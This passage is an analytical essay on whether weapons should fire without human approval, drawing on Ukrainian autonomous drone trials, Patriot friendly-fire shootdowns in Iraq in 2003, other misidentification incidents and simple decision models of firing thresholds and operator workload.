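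The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to. Nobody watched the attacks, so even the deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones found later. Ukraine also bans drones from autonomously targeting people in the final stage of an attack, though officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

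According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their own link, and Kokhanovskyy's description also suggests that they flew without one on purpose. Neither jamming nor anything else forced the operators to leave the choice of targets to the drones that day, though the test may have been a rehearsal for flying under heavy jamming.

The test is also weak evidence of a military gain. Ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, whereas CSIS reports that it takes one or two drones per target when a person chooses the target. But ten drones are a tiny sample, and there may have been few targets to find. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop was more effective. The public evidence does not support so firm a conclusion, but the result is what one would expect from a disappointing trial. Russia may have tried something similar.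 Homeland Security Newswire reports that Ukrainian air-defence commanders believe a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no operator.

### Keeping a decision when the link fails

The cheapest answer to jamming is for the pilot to choose the target before the link fails. The Decoder puts the price of one Ukrainian guidance module at $50 to $100. The method works as long as the pilot can see the target from outside the jammed area. CSIS reports that the range of target recognition software has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two in the best conditions. The pilot can therefore lock on earlier if the jamming reaches farther, but the target then looks smaller on the screen and the drone takes longer to reach it. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on from two kilometres away flies for 100 seconds, and it may be that nobody can change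 the decision in that time.

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it that carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming has no effect and the pilot can change course until impact. The length of the cable limits the range, and a longer spool is heavier and leaves less room for explosives. Cables also catch on trees and break, and the enemy may follow one back towards the pilot. Both sides in Ukraine use these drones near the front, but the cables are too short to reach targets such as oil refineries hundreds of kilometres away.

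Better radio links are another option. Ukraine's defence ministry says piloted drones from eight manufacturers hit targets up to 25 kilometres away in trials under active interference (korabelov.info, *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare*). This is the ministry's account of its own trials. Russian engineers will also adapt their jammers once they capture a few of the drones, so the advantage may not last.

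A person can select a fixed target, such as a bridge, a depot or a refinery, before launch, and the drone then only has to find its way there. Brecher and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they wrote that human control requires total confidence in communications. It requires a link at some point before the attack, which for a fixed target can be the day before.

The real gain from removing human approval under jamming is that a drone searching by itself can attack moving targets that nobody has seen yet, such as supply trucks far behind the Russian front. Where no link works, a drone under human control would have to leave these targets alone, and none of the substitutes helps much. The expert who spoke to UNN about the limits of autonomy would have the operator guide the drone to the right area first and let it search only there. He warned that after a drone flies 200 kilometres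 on its own, accumulated error could endanger friendly forces or civilians. A truck is also much harder to judge than a bomber on a runway, since civilians drive trucks too.

### Numbers

An attacker can also send more weapons than people can check. Suppose 40 objects approach an air base and the defence has 120 seconds to approve its shots. Three operators each review one object at a time, and each review takes 15 seconds.

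Three operators who each take 15 seconds per review can review 24 objects in 120 seconds (3 × 120 ÷ 15). The other 16 objects go unreviewed. If the system may not fire without approval, it lets all 16 through, even if it has classified them correctly and has interceptors ready.

Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Situation | Possible reviews | Objects left unreviewed |
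|---|---|---|
| 40 objects, 120 seconds, three operators, 15 seconds per review | 24 | 16 |
| The attacker sends 80 objects | 24 | 56 |
| The objects fly faster and leave 60 seconds | 12 | 28 |
| The defender has five operators | 40 | 0 |
| The defender detects the raid earlier and has 200 seconds | 40 | 0 |
| Each review takes 9 seconds | 40 | 0 |

The example assumes that the operators see all 40 objects at once, never review the same one twice and don't get tired, which makes their job easier than it would be in practice. But it also exaggerates the problem in some ways. Some of the 16 may be decoys or may be heading for an empty field. The base may also run out of interceptors first, and human approval reduces the number of shots only when the defence runs out of reviews before it runs out of anything else. If the base has only 20 interceptors ready to fire, three operators can review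 more objects than it can shoot at, so removing approval would not stop any more drones.

Adding operators looks like the simplest remedy, and two more would be enough here. The attacker can respond with more drones, and 80 objects would take ten operators. But the attacker loses its drones in every raid while the defender keeps its operators, so the defender may be able to keep up. It is harder to find people who can recognise a mistake. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to fly drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to one day. This widens the pool of pilots for a country short of soldiers, but half an hour of training doesn't teach anyone to question whether a radar track is right.

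Approving many objects at once saves more time. If 36 of the 40 objects fly in from the same direction at the same height and speed, one operator could spend a full minute checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft is among them and then approve the entire group. The other two operators could review the four that do not fit the pattern in half a minute, and the crew would finish with time to spare.

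Raid approval is a weaker check than approving each attack. The operator judges the group as a whole, so approving an attack on the drones also approves an attack on a damaged friendly aircraft flying home among them. An attacker who knows about the practice can also mix different weapons, heights and directions to break up the pattern. Raid approval works best against large formations of identical drones, which are also what overloads a crew.

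A defender can combine these methods and keep automatic fire for the objects people don't have time to review. The operators start with the objects that are hardest to classify, and the system may fire by itself only at a clear missile or drone that nobody has reviewed by the last moment for a useful shot. In the example, people would still check 24 objects, and the machine alone would decide on 16. If the crew switched the whole battery to automatic at the start, the machine would decide on all 40. Whether the 16 shots are worth taking depends on how often they would hit the wrong thing and on what the attackers would destroy if nobody fired at them.

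The Ukrainian military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers in direct combat, which CSIS calls an existential necessity because Russia's army is larger. According to UNIAN, autonomy could reduce the number of decisions each operator makes and let one person control several systems. Target lock partly achieves this, because the pilot can look for the next target while the first drone finishes its attack. But someone choosing targets for five drones has roughly a fifth of the time for each choice, and may approve targets without properly checking them.

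### A lawful enemy with the same weapons

The formula for the air base depends on the number of objects, the time available, the number of operators and the length of a review, but not on whether the attacker obeys the law. If an enemy sends 40 missiles, the crew will leave 16 unreviewed whether or not that enemy also bombs hospitals. If a lawless enemy sends one old drone a week, the crew can review every one, so removing human approval would gain the defender almost nothing.

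Brecher and colleagues combine the two reasons. After explaining the advantages of speed and of working without a network, they add that America's adversaries follow a different code of ethics and will care little for what human rights lawyers think. They also quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that authoritarian governments would naturally turn to full automation because they do not trust people. This is the best argument that an enemy's character affects what a defender needs. If Work was right, an unscrupulous enemy will probably field faster weapons in the future, and a defender should prepare for them.

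An enemy's morals give some indication of how fast its weapons will be, but a defender can get better evidence by watching the weapons themselves. Morals are also not a very reliable predictor. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, one of the first armies to send out drones with nobody in control belonged to a democracy under invasion, which had its own reasons to try it.

Some violations even make automation less useful. An enemy who moves ammunition in ambulances, or paints military trucks to look like aid trucks, obscures the visual differences that target recognition software relies on. A drone that leaves such vehicles alone will miss the ammunition, and one that attacks them will eventually hit a real ambulance. A person with other sources of information might be able to tell which vehicles are genuine, so such violations are a reason to keep human approval.

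The need for automatic fire also varies from hour to hour, even against the same enemy. The air base may need it for two minutes during a raid of 40 drones. An hour later, a single unknown aircraft may approach slowly enough for the crew to call it on the radio and check the list of friendly flights.

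## How automated weapons have hit friends and civilians

The US Army went to war in Iraq in 2003 with its Patriot batteries prepared for heavy missile attacks that never came. In 30 days, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot stopped eight of the missiles and probably the ninth, and none harmed coalition forces. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and a third friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot radar.

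### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second was descending through about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, instantly killing the crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system classified such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq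 was known to have.

IFF should have caught the mistake, but it failed at both ends. The battery sent an encrypted query and the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the crew with one source of identification, the encrypted code, which failed. The other Tornado's IFF was working, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, so a crew with the full picture of the airspace would have had good reason to doubt the symbol.

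The crew had about one minute to decide and launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The British summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes people deciding to fire, so there was a human in the loop. The Cove adds that the battery was at weapons tight, but that order did not prevent the launch because the target had been misidentified.

Removing human approval would probably have made no difference to the Tornado. The crew operating the weapon had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had almost no independent information and no training in spotting false alarms. A working data link or the missing codes might have saved the aircraft. A delay might also have saved it, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

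### The F-16 that fired at a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, according to press reports from the time. The pilot mistook the radar for part of an Iraqi missile system and fired at it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board's unclassified summary describes this incident in one sentence, which omits Patriot's classification of the aircraft, the IFF exchange, the operating mode and the time available. A lock-on also doesn't prove that the battery was about to fire. The incident is therefore weak evidence about automation, but it shows that a mistaken identification can endanger a defender's radar as well as its aircraft, because a pilot who believes an enemy radar is tracking him may fire on it first.

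### The US Navy F/A-18

In his last e-mail home, US Navy pilot Nathan White wrote that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch. According to Hawley, who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, crews therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could then prepare an engagement but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

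On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, and if Hawley is right, nobody had decided to shoot.

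NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes an official summary that the staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, which makes the launch sound more deliberate than it does in Hawley's account. His account deserves weight because his team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, though he also thought the Army had blamed the officer unfairly. Either way, commanders had improvised a safeguard within days, and it gave an ordinary-sounding order a second meaning.

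The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley later wrote that the system had reported a missile where there was nothing. In his account, radar interference created a false track, the interceptors flew towards it, and their own seekers found the F/A-18 instead. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and critic of Patriot, similarly told MIT Technology Review he thought that batteries placed close together might have picked up each other's radar signals, and that the interceptors had turned sharply to reach the aircraft they hit.

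Identification friend or foe (IFF) could have exposed the error if the system had misread White's aircraft, but if the track was false, even a perfect transponder would not have helped, because there was no aircraft where the crew were querying. The Defense Science Board says that encrypted IFF performed "very poorly" in the war, but does not say in its summary whether it failed on White's aircraft. There is also no published figure for how much time the crew had.

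An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to stop the missiles after launch, which could have prevented the death, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this conclusion hindsight and doubted that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

### What the investigators blamed

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

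The 18% is the share of Patriot's 11 engagements that shot down friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft it fired at. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The 18% is also a poor predictor for the next war, because with only 11 engagements the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 50%. Still, when Patriot fired in Iraq, the target was friendly far too often.

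The Defense Science Board found faults well beyond the launch decision. IFF performed poorly, and air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's operating protocol was also a poor match for the war. It was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as a force might need to do under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged, so even a small error rate was a serious danger to friendly aircraft.

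This bears on the argument that a defender must remove the human "when required". The Army had prepared for a situation where automation made sense, then kept operating that way when the situation was different. A few minutes of automatic fire during a raid would have put far fewer friendly aircraft at risk than a month of it.

Hawley traces the operators' trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. According to MIT Technology Review, President George H. W. Bush claimed that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later put the number at no more than four of 47. Tests before 2003 had also shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the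 operators' training.

That training relied on rote drills. A crew could master the routine but have little practice at judging whether a track made sense. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions at the batteries and command centres. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

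The first restriction, putting launchers on standby, left the automatic mode running and contributed to White's death. The US Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, and Patriot did not fire again during the war. Withdrawing the authority to fire therefore seemed less dangerous than it would have if another missile had arrived while a crew was waiting for permission. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar limits were still in force.

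The longer-term remedies covered more than permission to fire. The Army added oversight and training, and the Defense Science Board recommended better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators.

### When people made the decision

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised system that combines radar tracking with weapons control, but its captain authorised the shot. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

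The US Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. They had expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The computer's data were better than the crew's judgement, and closer attention to the data might have saved the passengers.

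In a less deadly mistake one night in December 2024, a similar ship, USS Gettysburg, fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile hit it, and both survived. The second jet's crew saw the explosion and then watched a missile turn towards them. It passed one to two plane lengths behind the aircraft, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

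Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed it on established patterns of miscommunication and oversight. The ship's commander had a poor grasp of what was happening around him, and his team could not help him regain a clear picture. The ship also treated a third friendly jet as a possible threat but did not fire at it. People ran the engagement, but they lacked much of the information they needed to control it effectively.

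It took longer to establish how the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. "Air defenses" can include fighter aircraft, but many readers took the term to mean missile batteries on the ground.

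Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident now suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground-launched missile. A former US pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads, fired from behind. Video apparently showed one of the F-15s falling without its tail fins. According to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, The Wall Street Journal cited a US official who said that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles.

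CBS News gave a conflicting account in June, saying that both Kuwaiti air defences and a fighter were involved, according to Middle East Eye's *CBS: Same F-15E crew member survived two aircraft losses during Iran war*. That may be a loose description of a fighter working with an air defence network. The best-supported account is still that one Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three aircraft, although it relies on unnamed officials.

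The number of losses is more certain. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data that also list three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire. Some accounts include a fourth F-15E, but a surface-to-air missile shot that one down over Iran about a month later. Its pilot survived and had reportedly also survived the Kuwaiti shootdown, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

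Some commentators had already treated the incident as a lesson about automation. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asked whether software had failed to recognise the IFF signals, but left open whether a fighter or a Patriot had fired. If a pilot fired, the losses count as human error unless investigators show that a computer misled him. Nobody has publicly established why he would have mistaken the F-15Es for enemy aircraft.

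### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

A drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders cited by Homeland Security Newswire believed it was fully autonomous because the wreckage apparently had no antenna for communicating with a pilot.

A drone with no antenna probably could not receive a command to stop, but it may not have chosen its own target. Someone could have programmed fixed coordinates before launch, as people do with many long-range weapons, and the drone could have flown there without assessing anything on the ground. An antenna missing from wreckage is also weaker evidence than one missing from an intact drone, because an explosion can destroy or scatter small parts.

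Investigators would need to find target-recognition software or a flight record, preferably both, to establish that software selected the victims. Even then, they would have to determine whether the software misidentified civilians as soldiers, attacked an object beside them, or attacked civilians because someone had instructed it to. The first two would be targeting errors, but the third would be a deliberate crime using a weapon that worked as intended.

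The case still matters because, if the commanders were right, nobody could call off the attack when civilians appeared. But it is not yet a confirmed example of an autonomous weapon mistaking civilians for a military target.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. According to Hawley's 2007 report, it leads people to monitor the system less carefully and accept its recommendations without much thought.

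Automation bias is hard to prove from one accident. The crew in the Tornado case believed the symbol on their screen, but they had little other evidence and had been trained to trust it. The officer in White's case seems instead to have misunderstood what the system would do with his order. An experiment can separate these causes better because researchers control what people see.

In an experiment published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an initial answer, and some then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. They could keep or change their answer, which let the researchers measure how much the advice influenced them.

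People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in their own ability and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public doing a task on a screen, not tired soldiers who believed a missile was coming at them. The experiment also measured general knowledge of AI, while a Patriot operator needs to know how one particular system fails. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often an air-defence crew would approve a mistaken shot. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some operators trust it too readily, so an army should test whether its training improves their decisions.

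People can also trust a machine too little, as the Vincennes crew did when it acted against correct data. Operators need to know when the system is likely to be right, which is much harder to teach than simply obeying or distrusting it.

### What the cases can show about removing the human

The incidents differ a lot in who or what made the final decision:

| Incident | Final decision | Apparent error | Deaths |
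|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The ship's captain authorised the shot | The crew misread an airliner as an attacking fighter | 290 |
| British Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew launched | The system classified an aircraft as a missile, and IFF failed | 2 |
| US F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | The pilot fired at the radar | The pilot took a friendly radar for an enemy one | 0 |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | The system launched automatically after an order to ready the launchers, according to Hawley | The system reported a ballistic missile that was not there | 1 |
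| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | The ship's crew fired | The crew took a returning aircraft for a threat | 0 |
| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | A Kuwaiti pilot probably fired | The cause of the misidentification is unknown | 0 |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 | Unknown; possibly the drone itself | Unknown | 3 |

Only the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is a well-documented case of an automatic launch at the wrong target, and even there a human order released the launcher. The table therefore doesn't show whether autonomous weapons make more or fewer mistakes than people. Most of the deaths were on the airliner because it carried 290 people, which has nothing to do with how often human operators make mistakes.

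A fair comparison of automatic fire with human approval would count correct decisions as well as accidents, and would compare cases with similar targets, traffic and time pressure. Crews are more likely to use automatic fire against fast missiles and human approval when the sky is quiet, so simply comparing the two records would confuse the effect of automation with the difficulty of the job. Armed forces keep much of the necessary information secret, and no good public comparison exists.

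Safety records are even harder to interpret because accidents are rare. Suppose two forces each fly 41,000 sorties per war and face the same risk, an average of two accidental shootdowns. By luck alone, each force would have no shootdowns in about one war in seven, and its government could easily credit that record to new software.

The record also leaves out many mistakes that people prevented. A press account in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators in 2003 seeing false missile tracks, some of which were friendly aircraft. In one command post, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" If a warning like that stops a launch, there is no wreckage and often no public inquiry. A list of accidents therefore tends to understate the value of human intervention and, to some extent, of automation, because an attack that automatic fire stops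 in time leaves no casualties to investigate.

Still, the cases help in judging particular safeguards. Approval did little to protect the Tornado because the missile crew had no independent way to identify it. For the F/A-18, requiring an explicit decision to launch after the launchers became ready would have given someone another chance to question the track, though it is uncertain whether someone with that training would have used it. Hawley sensibly notes that specialists can predict quite well what kinds of mistakes people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

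The confusion behind the F-15E losses over Kuwait may have come from an ordinary act of war, an Iranian air raid on a US base there. Iranian pilots later claimed on Iranian state television that they had caused the confusion by raiding the base with two F-5 fighters, according to *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), but they had an obvious reason to take credit.

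### One fault in many weapons

People make different mistakes partly because they see different things and have different experience. Copies of the same software usually make the same mistake when they receive the same input, so two forces with the same average error rate can face very different risks.

Suppose each of 100 operators flies one drone a day and has a 1% chance of attacking a civilian van by mistake. If their errors are independent, the force will average one such mistake a day. It will make more than five in a day less than once every 1,000 days. Another force has 100 drones with identical software. They make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day the light makes every drone classify vans as military trucks. This force also averages one mistake a day, but it makes all 100 on the same day.

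Testing can easily miss the second problem. A 30-day trial would have about a three in four chance of ending before the bad day. Adding drones to the trial would not help much if they all flew in the same weather, because they would repeat the same observation.

Patriot had some of these features in 2003. The broad missile criteria that caught the Tornado were programmed into the system, not misjudged by one crew, so another friendly aircraft with failed IFF and a similar flight path could have triggered the same error elsewhere. In White's case, two batteries reported a missile, which may have looked like independent confirmation, but two copies of the same system can make the same mistake. If Postol was right about interference, more batteries nearby could have produced more false tracks.

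Human errors can also repeat. The Kuwaiti pilot apparently shot down three aircraft in a row, and the Gettysburg fired at two within about a minute. The Army had also trained Patriot crews throughout the force to trust the same system. But a pilot runs out of missiles, and another pilot may notice that something is wrong. Software can make the same error in hundreds of places at once before any report reaches a commander.

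To stop a software fault from causing more mistaken attacks, someone has to notice that an attack was a mistake, recognise that the cause may affect other weapons and identify which ones use the faulty software. The force then has to halt those weapons or install a correction. Engineers can correct every connected weapon much faster than an army can retrain every operator.

A force can limit the damage by installing new software on a few weapons first and requiring a person to renew permission after a small number of attacks. It can also add a second sensor or classifier of a different design, so that a single fault is less likely to affect both. If the drone itself counts its attacks, the limit works even when jamming blocks a stop order. If 100 drones are searching without a radio link, their commander may learn of a fault after the first mistake and have no way to stop the other 99.

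## When waiting for a human costs more than a mistaken shot

If a crew checks every target, a missile will sometimes get through during a check, but if it checks none, it will sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft. Which approach is worse depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. A simple model can compare the two, and the result can change from hour to hour even with the same weapon and crew.

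### The firing threshold

Suppose a system has flagged an object as hostile, and p is the probability that it really is. M is the loss if the defence lets a hostile object through, and F is the loss if it hits a friend or a civilian. Assume for simplicity that every shot hits. Holding fire then loses p × M on average, while firing loses (1 − p) × F. Firing is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

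If hitting a friend and letting an attacker through are equally bad, the force should fire when the object is more likely hostile than not. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad, the probability that the object is hostile must exceed 90%. If letting an attacker through is nine times as bad, that probability need only exceed 10%.

M should include only the harm that the shot would prevent. If another battery would stop the missile half the time, M is half as large. M is close to zero for a drone heading towards an empty field.

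Estimates of the deaths from each mistake vary widely. Bertuccelli suggests that failing to shoot at a missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, shooting leads to fewer expected deaths once the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%. But few missiles would kill 1,000 people without a chemical, biological or nuclear warhead, and a mistaken shot at an airliner can kill hundreds.

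F also includes effects beyond the harm to the people on board. Fear of friendly fire limits the tactics forces are willing to use, and killing an ally's soldiers can damage a coalition when its members most need to cooperate. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993).

### Why the same machine can be good or bad

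To find p, a force needs three numbers. The base rate is the share of all detected objects that really are hostile, before the classifier has judged them. The detection rate is the share of hostile objects that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of friendly and civilian objects that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule combines them:

p = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

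An imaginary machine has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a quiet sky where one track in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones, and the machine flags 99 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 others. If it fires at everything it flags, about half of its shots hit friends or civilians.

Now suppose the same machine faces a raid in which 50 of 100 tracks are hostile. Over 100 such raids, it flags 4,950 of the 5,000 hostile tracks and five of the 5,000 others. Only about one shot in 1,000 hits a friend or civilian.

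Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false warnings.

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) applied this reasoning to air defence for the Pentagon. Ralston imagined four sources of identification: IFF, a visual observer, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, and a data network. Given the losses he assumed, and with 90% of aircraft friendly, a force should declare an aircraft hostile only if a hostile aircraft was at least 81 times likelier than a friendly one to produce the evidence. Under that rule, the force would identify only 13% of hostile aircraft as hostile, but it would mistake only 0.06% of friendly ones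 for hostile.

When 99% were friendly, the rule with the lowest expected penalty was never to fire. On Ralston's figures, evidence would need a strength of 891 to justify firing, but the most incriminating combination of readings reaches only 270. He thought this situation could arise after several days of a successful air campaign. He also tried an even mix of friends and enemies, with a heavier penalty for taking an enemy for a friend, and found that many more readings justified firing. He chose the sensor figures arbitrarily, so the percentages don't describe any real system. But whatever the sensor figures, firing requires stronger evidence when enemies are rarer.

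### What human approval is worth

Suppose a person reviews every object the machine flags. The person stops 80% of the mistaken shots, but the delay lets 10% of the flagged hostile objects through. For each flagged object, the review saves 0.8 × (1 − p) × F on average and loses 0.1 × p × M. Compared with automatic fire, it pays when

F / M > (0.1 / 0.8) × p / (1 − p).

In the quiet sky, human approval is worth the delay if F is more than about 0.12 times M, so it is worth it even if hitting a friend is only an eighth as bad as letting an attacker through. In the raid, it is worth the delay only if F is more than about 124 times M.

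Raids are rarely so tidy, though. If jamming and confusion raise the false-alarm rate to 5%, F has to exceed only about 2.5 times M. The force can also hold fire altogether, which is best when even a human would let too many mistakes through:

| Situation | Flagged objects that are hostile | Fire automatically if F is | Require human approval if F is | Hold fire if F is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sky, 0.1% false alarms | 50% | Below 0.12 M | 0.12 to 4.5 M | Above 4.5 M |
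| Raid, 0.1% false alarms | 99.9% | Below 124 M | 124 to 4,455 M | Above 4,455 M |
| Jammed raid, 5% false alarms | 95% | Below 2.5 M | 2.5 to 89 M | Above 89 M |

All of these figures are illustrative, including the human's 80% and 10%, and a different crew would have different break-even points. If the human caught only 20% of the mistakes, F would have to be about ten times M for approval to be worthwhile in the jammed raid.

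Experience with the machine can also change how well the person does. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an automatic alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. With many false alarms, people start to ignore the machine. In the quiet sky, where half the alarms are false, a crew might therefore let more than 10% of real attackers through.

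*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in robots that can either act or hand a decision to a fallback. The best setting moved from acting on every prediction to deferring often as the penalty for a mistake rose relative to the penalty for a deferral. Users have to set both penalties. The calculation also assumes that every deferral carries the same penalty and ignores mistakes by the fallback, so it would understate the harm of deferring to an air-defence crew with a growing queue of targets.

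A force can have a person review only some of the alarms. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies policies with two thresholds, which can leave clear cases to the machine and send doubtful ones to a person. In the jammed raid, the machine flags an average of 49.5 hostile objects and 2.5 others. Suppose 40 of the hostile objects and 0.25 of the others get a very high score. Reviewing everything prevents 2.0 mistaken shots per raid but lets 4.95 attackers through. Reviewing only the lower-scoring objects prevents 1.8 mistaken shots and lets 0.95 attackers through. If F equals M, full review does more harm than good in this raid, but partial review is worthwhile.

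### The sky over Iraq in 2003

Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy targets by even more in the 2003 Iraq war than in the example. If the hypothetical machine had had one chance to make a mistake on each of the 41,000 coalition sorties, it would have flagged 41 friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, and about four in five of its shots would have hit friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate per sortie about a twentieth of the machine's, yet those two shootdowns still made up almost a fifth of its engagements.

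Friendly aircraft probably outnumbered enemy targets even when a missile was in the air. If a sortie lasted three hours on average, about 170 coalition aircraft were flying at any moment. Patriot was also not assigned to shoot down aircraft, so firing at one had almost no benefit to offset the risk.

The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot facing missiles and aircraft at the same time, but still recommended more control for operators. In the simple model, a higher base rate of enemies is a reason for less review, but a mix of friendly and hostile aircraft also makes identification harder, and the higher false-alarm rate can cancel out the effect of the higher base rate.

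### When the numbers are wrong

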